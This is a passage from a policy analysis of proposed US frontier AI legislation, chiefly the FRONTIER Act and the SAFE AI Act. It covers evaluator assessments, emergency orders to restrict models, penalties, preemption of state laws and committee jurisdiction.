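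After receiving an assessment, a developer would have 14 days to tell the evaluator what it would fix, and the evaluator would have seven days to say whether those fixes were enough. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer would have to report to Commerce and publish a redacted version.

The first assessments could be years away. If the president signed the Act on June 30, 2027, Commerce would have until December 27 to write the licensing rules. If it licensed the first evaluator three months later, developers would have until late March 2029 to hire one, and the first assessment might not arrive until that September. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do the checking itself at first, because there is no independent private market for it yet. This would avoid waiting for private evaluators,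 but Commerce would have to find specialists to do the work.

### What the government may do with the results

A developer that misses a report, fails to hire an evaluator or denies the evaluator access could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. The Justice Department could sue to collect, as could state attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports. But the July text sets no clear penalty for a very large developer that receives a bad assessment and doesn't fix the problem. Publicity might push the company to act, but the only explicit power to stop a model applies in emergencies.

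Under that power, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk." An evaluator that found such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The process would then run as follows:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
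2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. Commerce must disclose the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order. It must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable on new findings.
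4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison.

The Act's process is much fairer than the letter Commerce sent Anthropic in June 2026. Every order would have to describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting the order, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. But courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. The order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a similar one under the Act could also end without any court deciding whether the danger was real.

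The Act's definition of catastrophic risk would also matter in a case like Anthropic's, in which the company argued that eight other models could do what had alarmed the government. The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible from "a source other than a foundation model," so information available only from other AI models would not be excluded. Anthropic could still argue that help available from several public models was "publicly available" under another part of the definition. The drafters should settle which reading they intend, because a developer's competitors will often have similar models.

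The emergency section would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Commerce sent another export-control letter on that ground, the letter would be unenforceable and the developer could sue. This limit is the bill's most direct response to the June episode, but it has two gaps. Officials could cite a different reason, such as the risk that Chinese military intelligence would use the model, and a court would then have to decide what their real reason was. The limit also applies only to models above 10^26 operations. Commerce could not use the new emergency power on a smaller but equally dangerous model, but the Act would not stop it from sending another letter.

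### Where national security comes in

The Act would require minimum standards for protecting model weights, since cybersecurity is one of the subjects every framework must cover. Private companies would also have to name anyone who owns 5 percent or more, which could reveal foreign investors. A developer that released a model confidentially for national-security reasons could send its report to Commerce and delay publication.

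The July text does not provide for classified testing. This is a weakness in testing for biological, nuclear and cyber risks, because a private evaluator may not know which details would help an attacker. Under Trump's June 2 order, the National Security Agency has a classified benchmark for cyber abilities, but the FRONTIER Act does not connect the evaluators to it.

The bill also does not mention critical infrastructure. An attack on a power grid would count if it caused enough deaths, injuries or property damage. A blackout that cost businesses $5 billion in lost sales but broke little equipment might not count, because it is unclear whether lost sales are property damage.

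Commerce would run the system through a new under secretary for AI security. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill creates this post in one line of its definitions, even though the under secretary would have to write several sets of rules within 180 days. The only money the bill authorizes for the work is fees to run the registry. The House Science Committee (2026) had drafted a separate bill in June for a Center for AI Security and Innovation, also in Commerce but under a different under secretary, so Congress would need to decide how the two offices relate to each other.

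Other members of Congress prefer other departments. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill would assign testing to the Energy Department. The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security order shutdowns, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Commerce already has the government's AI testing center and knows the industry, but it also promotes American business, and its conduct in June is a reason to be cautious about giving it more power.

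The Commerce Department would send notices of emergency orders to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and both Judiciary committees. The list omits House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, which oversee export controls, as well as the Armed Services and Intelligence committees. The members who know most about chip smuggling or Chinese hacking might therefore learn of an order secondhand.

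### The November revisions and the SAFE AI Act

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision creates an Office of AI Security in Commerce, has the government assign evaluators, and lets it issue corrective orders. It also widens incident reporting and makes the federal rules a minimum, leaving stricter state laws in force.

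If the government assigned evaluators to developers, the evaluators would no longer depend on the developer for their next contract, which is their strongest incentive to be lenient. But the government would then have to match scarce specialists to companies, and an administration could send a harsh evaluator to a company it disliked. Random assignment among qualified evaluators would reduce that danger.

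Corrective orders would let the government act on a bad assessment before there is an emergency. If an evaluator found that a developer's weights were poorly protected, the government could require better security without claiming that a catastrophe was imminent. This may be the most useful of the changes, since most safety problems are easier to fix before they become emergencies. Officials could use corrective orders far more often than emergency orders, so developers would need a quick way to appeal.

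Wider incident reporting could cover near misses such as the Hugging Face attack. Officials would learn more from these than from rare disasters, but a very broad definition of an incident would make serious cases hard to find among minor ones.

On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-Calif.), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Va.) released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Targeted News Service reports that they followed it with a discussion draft on December 2. The bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside review, with civil penalties. Its emergency power would let the government stop models that pose, in Jacobs' words, "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). She names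 critical infrastructure and national security among the things it should protect. The table shows how far the proposals have moved on two disputed points.

| Proposal | Outside checks | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Audits | Blocks laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Auditors and licensed evaluators, chosen by the developer | Blocks laws on three subjects, with no end date |
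| Trahan's revision, November | Evaluators assigned by the government | Federal minimum; stricter state laws stand |
| SAFE AI Act, November and December | Outside review | Federal minimum; stricter state laws stand |

The SAFE AI Act's emergency power resembles the one already in the FRONTIER Act. "Serious and immediate danger" sounds broader than a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, though the phrase is a sponsor's description, not a legal definition. A lower standard would let officials act sooner but would also make an order like the one against Anthropic easier to justify.

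### The arguments over state law

Developers' strongest argument for preemption is that they release one model to the whole country and should not have to satisfy 50 regulators. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents a uniform standard as a way to prevent a "patchwork of state regulations." In June, OpenAI also proposed a federal framework, which Khan (2026) examines provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

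Complying with different state rules costs companies money, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states disagree on important definitions and on who should be covered. But a company can meet most reporting duties by following the strictest version everywhere. For example, a developer that reports incidents within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline. Uniformity matters more when states have incompatible requirements, such as different tests that each take months of work, and Congress could limit preemption to such conflicts.

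Opponents of preemption argue that Congress is slow and that states must be able to respond to new dangers. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill addressed part of this criticism by preserving state laws on children, privacy, consumer protection and government purchases. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan announced that the advocacy group Public Knowledge backed the bill after that change. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, also praised the narrower preemption and the auditing rules in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

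The narrower version still left problems. It bars states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations," a phrase that could cover either future laws alone or any duty the federal Act lacks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause targets the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois, but a court would start with the bill's text. A state also could not have required a public safety framework from a company too small to count as a "large" developer, even though the federal Act would not require one from such a company either.

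Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objects that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Members of the public could confidentially report safety incidents, and an employee could presumably do the same. But a developer can break the rules without causing an incident, and the bill does not protect employees from retaliation. State whistleblower laws would probably remain in force, because the preemption clause concerns disclosures by developers, not their workers.

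A federal minimum would settle most of the states' objections, but it could lose Republican votes. Obernolte agreed to new duties for developers in a bill that also gave them a single national standard, and the revision undoes much of that bargain. At least one Republican, Maloy, accepts the other approach. She supports the SAFE AI Act, which she says "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own."

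### Committee action and the next Congress

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of September 9. Subramanyam had wanted a committee vote that month, and on September 16 Trahan and Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Two months later, both were still releasing summaries and outlines.

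The July bill expires when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The November and December texts are best read as proposals for the new Congress, since this one has almost no time left to pass them. Beyer says his group is still taking advice from experts and working with the committees of jurisdiction. The two bills now agree on state law and overlap on most of the rest, so combining them would be easier than in July. The new leaders of Energy and Commerce will have the most influence over whether the bills are combined.

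Senators disagree about whether to create a select committee on AI. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill and Sanders's data center moratorium both went to the Commerce Committee, while Banking handles chip exports and other committees handle defense and intelligence. A select committee could consider a model, the chips it runs on and the threat from foreign governments together. But existing committees would lose some authority, and a panel that could only hold hearings would give witnesses another hearing to attend without making a bill easier to pass. The Senate can give a select committee power over legislation, as it did when it created the Intelligence Committee in 1976. If an AI committee lacked that power, a bill like the FRONTIER Act would still have to go through Senate Commerce.
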